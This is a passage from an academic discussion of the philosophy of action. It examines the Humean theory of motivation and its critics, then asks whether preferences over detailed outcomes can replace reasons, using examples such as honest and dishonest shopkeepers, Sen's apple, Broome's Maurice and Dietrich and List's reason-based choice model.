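The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise. The first premise seems safest, since even philosophers who deny that reasons are causes often explain actions by their purposes. But some actions seem to have no purpose. Someone who hugs a friend out of joy may not be trying to bring anything about. Smith can answer that the goal of an action may be the action itself, so the person's goal is to hug the friend. This is plausible, but it makes having a goal much less demanding than aiming at a result.

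The second premise needs an account of what "must fit" means. Smith explains it by what beliefs and desires tend to do. The belief that it is dry outside tends to disappear when one looks out and sees rain. The desire to stay dry tends to survive getting wet, and disposes the person to find shelter. But the perception of rain has to be a state that itself aims to fit the world, so the analysis seems to assume the distinction it was meant to explain. Some people also give up a desire on learning that it is hopeless, and some cling to beliefs whatever they see. Alex Gregory, in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), argues that we should understand the distinction in normative terms. This is closer to Anscombe's shopper example, since she asked where the mistake lies. However, a norm about where the mistake lies does not by itself motivate anyone, so if Smith adopted the normative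 reading, he would need a further argument to connect it with motivation.

There might also be single states with both directions of fit, which philosophers call "besires". A woman's conviction that she ought to keep her promise may be a state that she should give up if it is false and that also disposes her to keep the promise. These two features are compatible, because the conviction is true if she *ought* to keep the promise, whereas the disposition is to make it the case that she *does*. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* develops the anti-Humean case along these lines. Humeans reply that she can have the belief without the motivation. During a depression she may believe as firmly as ever that she ought to keep her promise and yet feel no inclination to do so, which suggests that her belief and her desire were separate all along. The opponent can say that she no longer sees the promise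 in the same way, although she would still assent to the same sentence. That is hard to rule out, but it would be more convincing with an account of what she no longer sees.

One can object to the third premise that hopes, wishes and intentions are also states that the world must fit, and that it sounds odd to call them all desires. Smith replies that if "desire" is too narrow, Humeans can speak of pro-attitudes instead and define these as states that the world must fit. The third premise is then true by definition, and the real claim is that no belief could be such a state.

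Philip Pettit replied to Smith within months in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), objecting that Smith had neither brought out the central issue nor settled it. Smith's argument does leave an important question open. Even if a desire is present whenever someone acts, it may be there because of something else.

### Motivated desires

Thomas Nagel took up this question in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from desires we have for reasons. Suppose a woman knows that she will be in Rome in six weeks and will need to speak Italian then. She enrols in a class, and we can say that she wants to learn the language. According to Nagel, this is a *motivated* desire, which she has because she recognises that her future need gives her a reason now. On his view, she counts as wanting to learn Italian merely because this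 reason moves her, so the desire is not a separate source of motivation.

Wiest quotes Smith's answer that beliefs are "not the right kind of state to embody the having of goals". Even if a belief explains how the woman came to want to learn Italian, having that goal consists in wanting to learn it, not in the belief. This is enough to defend the claim that desire accompanies every action. But Nagel can accept that claim, because he was arguing that reason can give people new ends, and Smith's three premises don't rule this out.

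For this reason Neil Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, adds a second thesis to the claim that action requires a desire and no other mental states except a means-end belief. The second thesis, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is already among its premises. He complains that without it, reason would be the master of the passions, whereas Hume held that it was their slave. On his reading, Nagel accepts that action requires desire but rejects the second thesis. A Humean who holds both theses will say that the woman enrols because she already wants her future self to get by, or dreads being lost for words. Someone who did not care about her own future could have all the same beliefs and not enrol.

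The second thesis matters for ethics because many philosophers want to hold both that moral judgements are beliefs and that they motivate by themselves. These claims cannot both be true if no belief can motivate by itself or produce a new desire by reasoning alone. Smith avoids the conflict by allowing reason to produce desires, whereas Sinhababu accepts that one of the two claims must be false.

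### The man who turns on radios

Quinn used the example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios, but sees nothing good in doing so, to ask how a desire could make an action reasonable. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, the man desires that radios be on. He also believes that turning this knob will turn on this radio. Yet this desire and belief don't seem to give him even a slight reason to turn the knob. Quinn concluded that an action is reasonable because the agent sees some good in it, and that a mere disposition to act does nothing to make it reasonable.

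A Humean can reply that this conclusion is about normative reasons, whereas the theory of motivation is about what moves people, and the man's disposition does move him. This reply is a good defence of the claim that action requires desire, but it leaves a problem for Smith's definition, on which *every* suitable pair of desire and belief is a motivating reason. A motivating reason should make an action intelligible, and the radio man's desire and belief don't do that.

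Other Humeans deny that he has a desire. They say that people who desire something also take pleasure in the thought of it and are uncomfortable at the thought of its absence. If we add these feelings to the example, the man has an odd taste, like someone who can't bear a crooked picture, and it is no longer obvious that he has no reason to reach for the knob. Without the feelings, his behaviour looks more like a tic. But if it is still an action, it is an action without a desire, and the theory is false of him. Sinhababu can accept this possibility, because he defends the theory only as a claim about how human beings are psychologically able to act, and nobody has shown that any human being is like the radio man. Someone who thinks the theory is true of every possible agent cannot dismiss him so easily.

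### Scanlon on desire and attention

T. M. Scanlon offers a richer account of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and uses it to argue against the Humean theory. A person desires something in his "directed-attention sense" if her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. The radio man has no such desire about radios. For Scanlon, desiring something already means being struck by apparent reasons for it, so desire cannot be something more basic that turns neutral facts into motives.

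Scanlon also thinks that people often act without any such desire. Someone who has to give a friend bad news does not keep finding the idea attractive, and would naturally say that she has no desire to do it. She does it because she thinks the friend ought to know. Even when an agent has a desire, he says, she is motivated by seeing some consideration as a reason, and the desire is not an additional source of motivation.

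Sinhababu replies that in everyday speech "desire" often means only *positive* desire, the kind that makes a prospect attractive. People also have aversions. The bearer of bad news is averse to upsetting her friend and more averse to leaving her friend in the dark. Both options are unpleasant, so she goes ahead with a heavy heart. He adds that Scanlon has trouble explaining the heavy heart, because it is not clear why seeing a reason and acting on it should be unpleasant. Scanlon could explain the feeling separately, but Sinhababu thinks it is better to explain both the action and the feeling with one state.

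### Sinhababu's account of what desires do

This reply depends on a general account of desire with five parts:

- A desire motivates action, and the motivation grows with the strength of the desire and with how probable the person thinks it is that the action will bring about what she desires.
- She feels pleasure when what she desires becomes more likely or when she pictures it vividly, and displeasure in the opposite cases.
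- Her attention goes to things she associates with what she desires. A hungry person who enters a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table.
- Positive desires bring delight or disappointment, and aversions bring relief or anxiety.
- Vivid images strengthen a desire, especially its emotional effects.

Sinhababu takes the point about images from Hume's discussion of a story about Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks, but the Athenians heard only that it would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted it down. Hume doubted that this proved any great love of justice. He thought "advantage" was too abstract to excite anyone, and that the citizens might have voted the other way if they could have pictured the burning fleet.

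Sinhababu uses the account to explain the sense of obligation, which many philosophers have thought quite unlike desire. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, and as he sits down to mark them, his friends invite him to a party. If he is tempted, the party looks exciting and the marking dreary, but the thought of facing the students empty-handed makes him anxious. Aversions produce anxiety, so Sinhababu suggests that an aversion to breaking his obligations keeps the teacher at his desk. Alternatively, his belief that he ought to mark the papers could produce both the anxiety and the motivation. Sinhababu answers that every theory of motivation has to include aversions anyway. A man who moves away from a swarm of bees feels anxious rather than disappointed, and no moral belief explains that. If aversion also explains the teacher's behaviour, we don't need a special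 kind of moral motivation.

A more dependable teacher may not weigh the party against the papers at all. He regrets missing the party but feels he has to do the marking. His aversion to breaking an obligation must be strong, since it outweighs his desire to go, yet he hardly feels it. Sinhababu gives two explanations. "Breaking an obligation" is an abstract idea that brings few images to mind, and the teacher knows he is reliable, so he never seriously imagines letting his students down. Most people would be just as calm turning down $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window, although their desire not to die is strong. People also feel they have no choice in cases unrelated to morality, such as when they have to miss a party on Friday because they have already paid for a flight on Thursday.

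In a related case from Scanlon, the head of a philosophy department sets aside his personal interests when making decisions for the department, treating them as irrelevant rather than outweighed. Sinhababu attributes to him an aversion to letting his own interests decide such matters. Because the man knows he has this aversion, he doesn't see acting on those interests as a real possibility, and people do not weigh what they think they cannot have. Scanlon had anticipated a reply of this kind and objected that a desire about one's other desires is just one more desire, with no authority to rule the others out. Sinhababu grants that the man *regards* the exclusion as authoritative but denies that we need real authority to explain his behaviour. This may well account for how the man thinks and acts, but it does not show whether he is right to exclude his own interests, and Sinhababu does not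 say that it does.

Stephen Darwall gives the hardest case for the claim that new desires always come from old ones. In his example, Roberta grows up comfortably and knows only vaguely that there is suffering in the world. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South who suffer from lung disease and earn low wages, and whose employers break the law to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall denies that she must already have wanted to relieve suffering, and asks why, if she had, she never looked into how to do it.

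Sinhababu takes her shock as evidence of an earlier desire that other people not suffer, since people are typically dismayed to learn that something they are averse to is happening. The desire lay dormant because nothing in her surroundings aroused it. He strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, for example, but rarely thinks about it because he believes she is safe. He then imagines a second viewer, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is somewhat sadistic. Pinkerton watches the same film, understands it just as well, and looks for a summer job breaking up the union. If the film alone could motivate people, it should have motivated both viewers in the same way.

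Pinkerton's case shows that the facts in the film are not sufficient to motivate someone, but an opponent of the Humean theory need not think that they are. She can say that Roberta recognised a reason which Pinkerton failed to recognise. Sinhababu's positive evidence for an earlier desire is Roberta's dismay, but her belief that the workers are being wronged might also produce dismay. He then appeals to simplicity. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust move people by way of desire, whereas nobody has an equally uncontroversial example of belief motivating alone. Knowing more about Roberta's past would help to decide between the two explanations. An earlier desire would be a good explanation if she had always flinched at other people's injuries, but if she had never shown any sign of minding them, calling the desire dormant would look like a way of protecting the theory.

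He also offers an explanation of weakness of will. One night he stays up watching a repeat of *Buffy* although he judges that he should go to bed, and in the morning he stays in bed although he judges that he should go to a conference. Each time, the object of the desire he acts on is vividly present, while the object of the desire that guides his judgement is not. He thinks all cases are like this, but Davidson's toothbrusher seems to be an exception. The toothbrusher can feel the warm bed and his reasons for brushing are remote, yet he gets up. Perhaps his unbrushed teeth feel unpleasant enough to make the difference, but nothing in Davidson's story suggests it.

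### How broad is "desire"?

Opponents have long suspected that the Humean theory seems plausible because "desire" is ambiguous. If the word covers any state that disposes a person to bring something about, everyone who acts has a desire, and the theory is close to trivial. If it means wanting something in the ordinary sense, the theory is interesting, but the teacher who says "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do" looks like a counterexample. Michael Huemer raises this objection in *Moral Motivation*, and the thesis *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* discusses a version called "Platts' dilemma". Sinhababu mentions G. F. Schueler's book *Desire* (1995) as the fullest statement of the general complaint.

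Smith in effect accepts the broad meaning of "desire" and denies that it makes his view trivial. Smith (2009), in *Humeanism, Psychologism, and the Normative Story*, presents Humeanism as a claim about what makes something an action, so that a movement with no desire behind it would not be an action. Such a claim does not need psychological evidence, and it can still be informative if it rules something out. Smith wants to rule out that a belief could ever be the state that moves someone, but the broad definition alone does not do so. Some philosophers think that to desire to do something just *is* to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, and they can agree that every action has a desire behind it. To exclude their view, Smith has to show that beliefs and desires are always distinct, and his case for this depends entirely on his account of direction of fit.

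Sinhababu accepts the other half of the dilemma. By "desire" he means a state with the five features he lists, and he says we should reject his theory if people lacked the experiences it predicts. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) likewise presents the theory as the best explanation of how human beings act, think and feel. This makes the theory substantive, but most of the evidence in the 2009 paper comes from familiar experiences and imagined people, and the argument often depends on which of two explanations is simpler. That is a respectable way to argue, but it is less secure than showing that desire in his sense is present whenever people act, including when they act out of habit or in a hurry and feel little.

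The two meanings may also explain why philosophers disagree about whether the theory is standard. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls it "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind, while a review of Sinhababu's 2017 book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says it stopped being standard long ago. Few people object to the broad claim that action requires some goal-directed state, but many more object to the claim that reasoning can never give us a new goal.

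### From desires to preferences

Even if the Humean theory is true in its strongest form, it doesn't follow that a ranking of someone's options captures why she acts. A desire need not involve ranking one's options. Jill can want to arrive early without ranking an early arrival against anything except a late one. We have to combine her desires to derive her preference for the train, and people with different desires can end up with the same preference.

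Suppose Jill and Ruth both have a desire of strength 2 to arrive early, which favours the plane. Jill also has an aversion of strength 5 to flying, and Ruth has an aversion of strength 5 to adding to carbon emissions. If the strengths add up, the train wins by 5 to 2 for each of them, so both rank it above the plane. Now imagine an airline introduces a plane that emits no more than the train. Ruth's aversion no longer favours the train, so she flies, while Jill still takes the train. Only desires move Jill and Ruth, but their original ranking does not show how those desires differ.

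Humeans also have reasons to want more than a preference ranking. The tempted teacher and the dependable one both choose the papers over the party, but Sinhababu holds that they differ in what they picture, what they attend to and how they feel. Hume's Athenians might have reversed their vote without acquiring any new desire if someone had described the same plan more vividly. Many desires also depend on others as means to ends. Ruth's wish for a train ticket depends on her concern about emissions, but a ranking of her preferences does not show this dependence.

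Someone who wants to reduce reasons to preferences can reply that the ranking was too coarse, and that if Jill and Ruth had ranked journeys described in more detail, including emissions, their rankings would have differed. That may be right, but the Humean theory doesn't support this reply, and a philosopher who thinks that beliefs can motivate on their own could also make it.

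## Whether preferences over detailed outcomes can replace reasons

Ellen and Victor each keep a shop, and both always give correct change, Ellen because it is honest and Victor because a customer who catches him cheating will tell the neighbours. Kant used a similar shopkeeper to distinguish acting out of duty from acting out of self-interest. On an ordinary day, each can give correct change or short-change a customer who will notice. Both rank giving correct change higher, so they make the same choice and rank their available options the same way. But if customers could not discover the cheating, Ellen would still give correct change, while Victor would start to short-change them occasionally.

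A defender of preferences can reply, as in the case of Jill and Ruth, that the ranking was too coarse. "Short-changing the customer" covers both cheating in full view and cheating unseen, and these need separate positions in the ranking. Once we describe the outcomes in enough detail to separate them, Ellen and Victor have different preferences, and it is no longer obvious that we need to mention their reasons.

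### What a finer description recovers

Suppose we describe each outcome by whether the shopkeeper gives correct change and whether he or she keeps a good name. The rankings might then look like this, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome | Ellen | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct change, keeps good name | 1 | 2 |
| Gives correct change, loses good name ("being honest at a cost") | 2 | 4 |
| Gives short change, keeps good name ("cheating unseen") | 3 | 1 |
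| Gives short change, loses good name | 4 | 3 |

On an ordinary day, Ellen and Victor both choose honesty with a good name over cheating with a bad one. When nobody can discover the cheating, Ellen still chooses honesty, but Victor cheats. If a faulty till had been giving every customer too little change for weeks, correcting it would look like a confession, while leaving it alone would go unnoticed. Ellen would correct it even though she would lose her good name, and Victor would leave it alone. The four outcomes make six pairs, and the two shopkeepers agree about three and disagree about three.

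The table also shows which features matter to each shopkeeper. When two outcomes differ only in honesty, Ellen always ranks correct change higher, while Victor always ranks short change higher because he gets the coins. When two outcomes differ only in reputation, both prefer to keep their good name. We have therefore learned much of what we wanted to know about their reasons from their preferences alone.

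But the table's author had to decide how to describe the outcomes. A table that classified them by the customer's age or the weight of the coins would not have shown the difference between Ellen and Victor, however long it was. This table shows it because its author already suspected that honesty and reputation were the shopkeepers' reasons.

Sometimes even the most detailed description of outcomes cannot distinguish two reasons. Imagine a third shopkeeper who gives correct change because God commands it, and who thinks that God could not have commanded anything else. In every outcome he considers possible, he is honest exactly when he obeys God, so his ranking of those outcomes cannot show which of the two he cares about, and it might match Ellen's exactly. We could ask him to rank an outcome in which God commands cheating, but he thinks that is impossible, so it is unclear what we would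 learn from his answer. Most people can at least imagine outcomes that satisfy one of their reasons but not another, so this case limits the reply without refuting it.

### Sen's apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a case in which the coarse description does not even yield a consistent ranking. A dinner guest will take a particular apple from a bowl of two, but if that apple were the only one in the bowl, he would take nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. His choices violate a standard condition called contraction consistency, which says that someone who chooses an option from a larger set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

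Redescribing the outcomes removes the conflict. The guest ranks taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else first, taking no apple second, and taking the last apple third. This is an ordinary ranking, and it yields both choices.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss a version with a large, a medium and a small apple. At home this guest takes larger apples over smaller ones. At dinner he takes the medium apple when all three are there, and the small one when the large one is gone. They think calling him irrational would explain this badly, since something besides the size of the apples obviously matters to him. But we cannot tell from his choices at this table which of several explanations is right. He may have elaborate preferences over combinations of apples and settings, he may be following a norm of politeness, or he may want the other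 guests to think well of him.

We can look for further choices that would show whether the guest wants approval. If he does, he might take the large apple while his host is out of the room, just as Victor would cheat unseen. A defender of preferences can accept this and add "while nobody is looking" to the description. So Sen's case shows that preferences can represent politeness only if the description of an apple includes facts about the other apples, not that they can't represent it at all.

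### Maurice's cycle

Once we allow such facts into the description, it is hard to say where to stop. The philosopher John Broome raised the problem with an example about a man called Maurice, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. Turning down the mountains for Rome does not seem cowardly to him, only cultured. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences form a cycle:

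home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

This violates transitivity, yet Maurice seems to make sense. The usual solution is to treat staying at home as two outcomes, depending on whether it is cowardly:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The cycle has gone, and Maurice counts as consistent.

Unfortunately, the same method works for people whose preferences make no sense. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairings. If we distinguish "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we can put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, which makes Herb as consistent as Maurice.

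We can always remove a violation of transitivity by including the rejected alternative in the description of each outcome. Transitivity constrains people only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, and under these descriptions no outcome does. Leaving ties aside, there are eight possible patterns of preference among three options, and transitivity excludes the two that are cycles. With five options there are 1,024 patterns, and transitivity allows only 120. If we can redescribe the outcomes without restriction, it allows all 1,024.

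### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this problem against a view about rationality. A "Humean" here thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, following Hume's remark about the scratched finger rather than the Humean theory of motivation. An extreme Humean thinks that no combination of preferences is irrational either, while a moderate Humean thinks that some are, such as cycles. Most decision theorists seem to be moderate Humeans, since their axioms require only consistency.

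Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in roughly these steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, although his preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle.
3. We can reconcile these claims by distinguishing two ways of staying at home.
4. If people may draw any such distinction they like, transitivity excludes nothing.
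5. So rationality must limit either which outcomes people may distinguish or which of the distinguished outcomes they may prefer to one another.
6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either limit.
7. So she must become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

The sixth step is the controversial one. To stop Herb from escaping, we have to say either that Fiat is the same outcome whatever he could have bought instead, or that he must be indifferent between the two versions of it. Either way, Herb may not prefer one version to the other, whatever his other preferences are. But a Humean is supposed to think that people may prefer anything to anything, provided they are consistent.

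Broome thinks we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and that a difference in how good they are is what makes this preference rational. If staying at home really is cowardly when Maurice could have gone mountaineering, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, so he may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when he couldn't have gone.

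This rule is hard to apply. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to visit any. If feeling silly counts as a relevant difference, it is not obvious why Herb's dislike of certain pairings shouldn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice can reasonably ask what he would gain by ignoring something he would feel all afternoon. To settle this, we have to decide whether feeling silly makes his day worse, which is close to deciding whether he has a reason to avoid it. The rule therefore depends on judgements about normative reasons. Broome would not mind this, but it is unwelcome to anyone who hoped that detailed preferences could replace talk of reasons.

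### Answers on behalf of the Humean

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier is sympathetic to Humeanism but denies that redescribing outcomes always makes preferences rational. For Maurice's new ranking to be transitive, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because staying at home becomes cowardly once he could go mountaineering. Dreier calls such a preference *non-practical*. Maurice can still ask himself whether he would rather stay at home if it weren't cowardly, and since mountains frighten him, the answer is probably yes. If the answer were no, his preferences would be intransitive however we described them. He would also be irrational if he had never cared about cowardice and simply hadn't noticed the cycle.

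Decision theory already relies on some preferences that nobody could act on. Filipović points out that Leonard Savage's standard version of the theory ranks acts that lead to the same outcome whatever the world is like, which real acts almost never do.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong result for some reasonable people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would choose home over skiing, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier has a fairly good answer. He can apply the test to the outcome that changes in her story, which is Rome. She then passes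 if she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she may well do so. Mamou foresees an amendment along these lines and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational. That is a drawback, but people could wait to make these comparisons until someone challenges them.

Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb can pass the test too if he says he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen. If anyone with cyclic preferences can supply the missing preferences, Dreier's test excludes very little. A Humean might answer that Herb's only objective is a high return, and that the pairings do not affect the return. Moderate Humeans already accept that preferences about means should fit preferences about ends, so they can criticise Herb without telling him what to want. But if Herb also cared about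 the pairings for their own sake, a Humean would have to accept his preferences as eccentric but rational.

Mamou gives a different defence, arguing that decision theory applies only after someone has described the choice, and that it assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if he says that home, Rome and mountaineering are the only outcomes that matter to him, but not if he says that cowardice matters too. A separate theory has to determine which description is correct, so leaving that question open is no objection to moderate Humeanism.

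An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates what such a theory would have to settle. They asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was worded as "400 people will die", most preferred the gamble. Decision theorists usually call this inconsistent, since the two certain options have the same result. Mamou notes that this assumes people care only about the number of deaths. If they also cared about the difference between saving people and letting them die, we might have to describe the two certain options as different outcomes.

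As Filipović observes, this defence only moves the problem, because Herb will insist that he cares about the pairings too. Filipović suggests giving up the redescriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not in others. Mamou suspects that a theory of description would need to add caring as a basic attitude, beyond the beliefs and desires that decision theory already represents.

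Broome's argument is about which preferences are rational, so someone who only wants to describe people can ignore part of it. We can record that cowardice matters to Maurice without deciding whether it should. But we still need to know which differences between outcomes matter to him. Broome would identify them by what is good, and Dreier and Mamou by what Maurice cares about, but a ranking of home, Rome and mountaineering doesn't include either kind of information.

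### Commitment

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that people choose what they prefer. Sen questioned this in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Suppose someone hears that strangers are being tortured and acts to stop it. If the news makes her feel ill, she acts from sympathy, and ending the torture makes her better off too. If the news does not affect her own welfare but she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to leave one worse off than an available alternative would. Ellen probably acts from commitment when she loses her good name by being honest, but Victor's honesty never comes from commitment.

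In later work, Sen argued that people also set aside their own *goals*. His example is an airline passenger enjoying the sun through her window. The man beside her asks her to lower the blind so he can play a computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of time and does not share his aim, but she lowers the blind. Sen thought that a theory on which people always pursue their own goals would misdescribe her.

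Hausman objects that commitment conflicts with preference only if "preference" means a ranking by one's own expected advantage. On his view, preferences are total comparative evaluations, which can take account of moral principles and other people's requests. The woman who acts against torture even though it leaves her worse off prefers to do so, all things considered, and the passenger prefers lowering the blind to refusing. Economists can therefore keep the link between preference and choice, as long as they stop assuming that people benefit whenever they get what they prefer.

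Hausman seems right about this, but his broad notion of preference does not make Sen's distinction redundant. Someone acting from sympathy and someone acting from commitment can have the same total ranking of intervening and doing nothing. To separate them, we might add an outcome in which the torture continues but they forget they ever heard of it. Someone concerned only with her own distress would find this nearly as good as stopping the torture, while someone acting from commitment would find it no better than doing nothing. So a preference can include a commitment, but we have to know the person's reasons for the preference to tell whether it does.

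### Mental states or summaries of choice

Whether a preference can have reasons behind it depends on what preferences are. *Behaviourists* about preference hold, like Samuelson, that preferences only summarise choices, while *mentalists* hold that they are real states of mind. Behaviourism went out of fashion in psychology decades ago but is still influential in economics. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version, "mindless economics", in which two theories that imply the same choices count as the same theory. On their view, it would be a mistake to ask whether Sen's guest is polite or seeking approval if both explanations implied the same choices.

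Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists have only pots and ruins for evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could accept only choices as evidence without believing that only choices are real, and so could still be a mentalist. Dietrich and List also point out that the phrase "revealed preference" itself suggests that choices reveal something.

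Their positive argument compares preferences with electrons. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that the things our best theories posit exist, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions posit something that plays the role of preferences, so if economics is a normal science, we should provisionally accept that preferences exist. The argument is valid, but a behaviourist can question whether these theories are good enough to justify the conclusion, since a theory can predict what shoppers buy without being right about what goes on in their heads.

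Most defenders of the behavioural view are not much interested in why people act. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, wants to explain actions by people's beliefs and desires, but defends the view by arguing that mentalism about preferences doesn't help. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee more but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision-theoretic model has to rank outcomes such as "coffee, with no meeting, when there is enough milk and she is not late", because just ranking coffee above tea would be wrong on the second day.

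According to Thoma, people often have no attitude to such a detailed outcome. Half asleep on the first morning, she thinks only of delicious coffee. She would have made tea if she had had a meeting, so a detailed model fits her behaviour, but she has never compared the detailed outcomes. She draws some support from psychological evidence that people often construct their preferences only when asked for them, and from models in which a person considers one aspect of an option at a time and stops when the case for it is strong enough. A behavioural model can describe all of these people, and also rats and pigeons, whose choices are consistent enough for economists to model.

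A mentalist can answer that an attitude need not be conscious. Thoma's disposition to switch to tea when she has a meeting is real, and on a functionalist view, which defines mental states by the role they play, that may be enough for a preference. Thoma replies that the detailed preference does not play the role of a desire, because her general liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm explain what she does. Dietrich and List could say that their models are idealised, as models of planets are, and need not match every detail of what people think. This leaves room for preferences that no one has consciously formed, but it doesn't show that such preferences explain much.

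The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest about whether preferences can replace reasons. Thoma accepts that a modeller must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, since Victor cheats only when he *thinks* nobody will notice. Dietrich and List say that choices alone often don't settle which explanation is correct, and they recommend adding evidence from new kinds of choices, from what people say, and from psychology. Neither side holds that a preference between two fully described outcomes is itself the agent's reason.

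### Reproducing, predicting and explaining choices

Preferences over detailed outcomes can reproduce almost any set of choices. They fit the choices of the shopkeepers, the guest and Maurice without implying that any of them is irrational. But if we put no limit on how outcomes are described, they also fit the choices of Herb and everyone else, so finding detailed preferences that fit a person's choices is not evidence that we have understood her.

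To predict new choices from preferences, we need to limit how finely we distinguish outcomes. Suppose we have seen Maurice choose home over Rome and Rome over mountaineering. If we describe the outcomes coarsely, we will wrongly predict that he would choose home over mountaineering. If we count staying at home as a different outcome each time the alternative changes, and do the same for the other options, we can't predict what he will choose. If we know that he hates being a coward, we will predict that he goes mountaineering. We will also predict that he would happily stay at home if a doctor had told him not to climb, since staying would no longer be cowardly.

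The need for a limit grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that an outcome can either have or lack make 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, far more than anyone could observe a person choosing between. A defender of preferences can sensibly assume that a few features matter and that each matters in much the same way across many outcomes. This assumption may lead to good predictions without anyone using the word "reason". But the predictions then come from a claim about what the person takes to count for and against an option, rather than from the ranking alone.

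Preferences do least well at *explaining* choices. Thoma imagines watching a child swap one mythical-creature card for another. If we ask why and the child says "because I preferred it", we learn hardly anything. A complete description of the card doesn't help, because for any particular feature, we still don't know whether the child chose the card "because of it, or in spite of it". A pattern of choices can help, as it did with the shopkeepers, because it lets us compare outcomes that differ in one feature at a time.

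Even a complete pattern of preferences can leave out why someone acted on a particular occasion. Ellen's ranking shows that she cares about her good name as well as honesty, since she would rather be honest with a good name than honest without one. One morning, a notorious gossip is watching her count out the change. Honesty and her good name both favour giving the correct amount, and either would have been enough. She may be thinking of what is honest, as usual, or for once only of the gossip. Her ranking of all four outcomes and her action are the same in both cases, but her reason is different.

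## Theories in which reasons produce preferences

We can't tell from Ellen's ranking of outcomes whether honesty or the watching gossip moved her that morning. A theory that derives people's preferences from their reasons might do better. Dietrich and List (2013) propose one in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. They object that standard decision theory treats a person's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed, so she can change her mind about an action only by learning something new about its likely results. In their theory, she can also change her mind because different reasons start to move her.

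### From reasons to preferences

The theory has five parts:

- A set X of alternatives, such as the meals on a menu.
- A set of possible reasons, which are propositions true of some alternatives and false of others, such as "it is healthy".
- A set M, containing the possible reasons that motivate the agent at the moment.
- A preference order for each possible M. The expression x ≿_M y means that she ranks x at least as high as y when the reasons in M motivate her.
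- A single weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks *combinations* of reasons.

The last part generates the preferences. The agent compares the motivating reasons that are true of x with those that are true of y, and ranks the alternatives accordingly:

x ≿_M y if and only if {R ∈ M : R is true of x} ≥ {R ∈ M : R is true of y}

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate this with cakes, but lunch will do as well. Suppose Nadia can have lentil curry, which is tasty and healthy, boiled cabbage, which is only healthy, chips, which are only tasty, or a stale doughnut, which is neither. Her weighing relation is

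{tasty, healthy} > {healthy} > {tasty} > ∅

where ∅ is the empty combination. Her ranking of the meals then depends on M as follows, with 1 as the best and "=" marking a tie:

| Meal | M = {tasty} | M = {healthy} | M = {tasty, healthy} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | 1= | 1= | 1 |
| Boiled cabbage | 3= | 1= | 2 |
| Chips | 1= | 3= | 3 |
| Stale doughnut | 3= | 3= | 4 |

At first only taste motivates Nadia, and she prefers chips to cabbage. Then a friend mentions his blood pressure, "healthy" is added to M, and she now prefers cabbage to chips. She already knew that cabbage was healthier, so she has learned nothing about the meals. Her weighing relation hasn't changed either. It always ranked {healthy} above {tasty}, but while "healthy" was outside M, only taste affected her preference.

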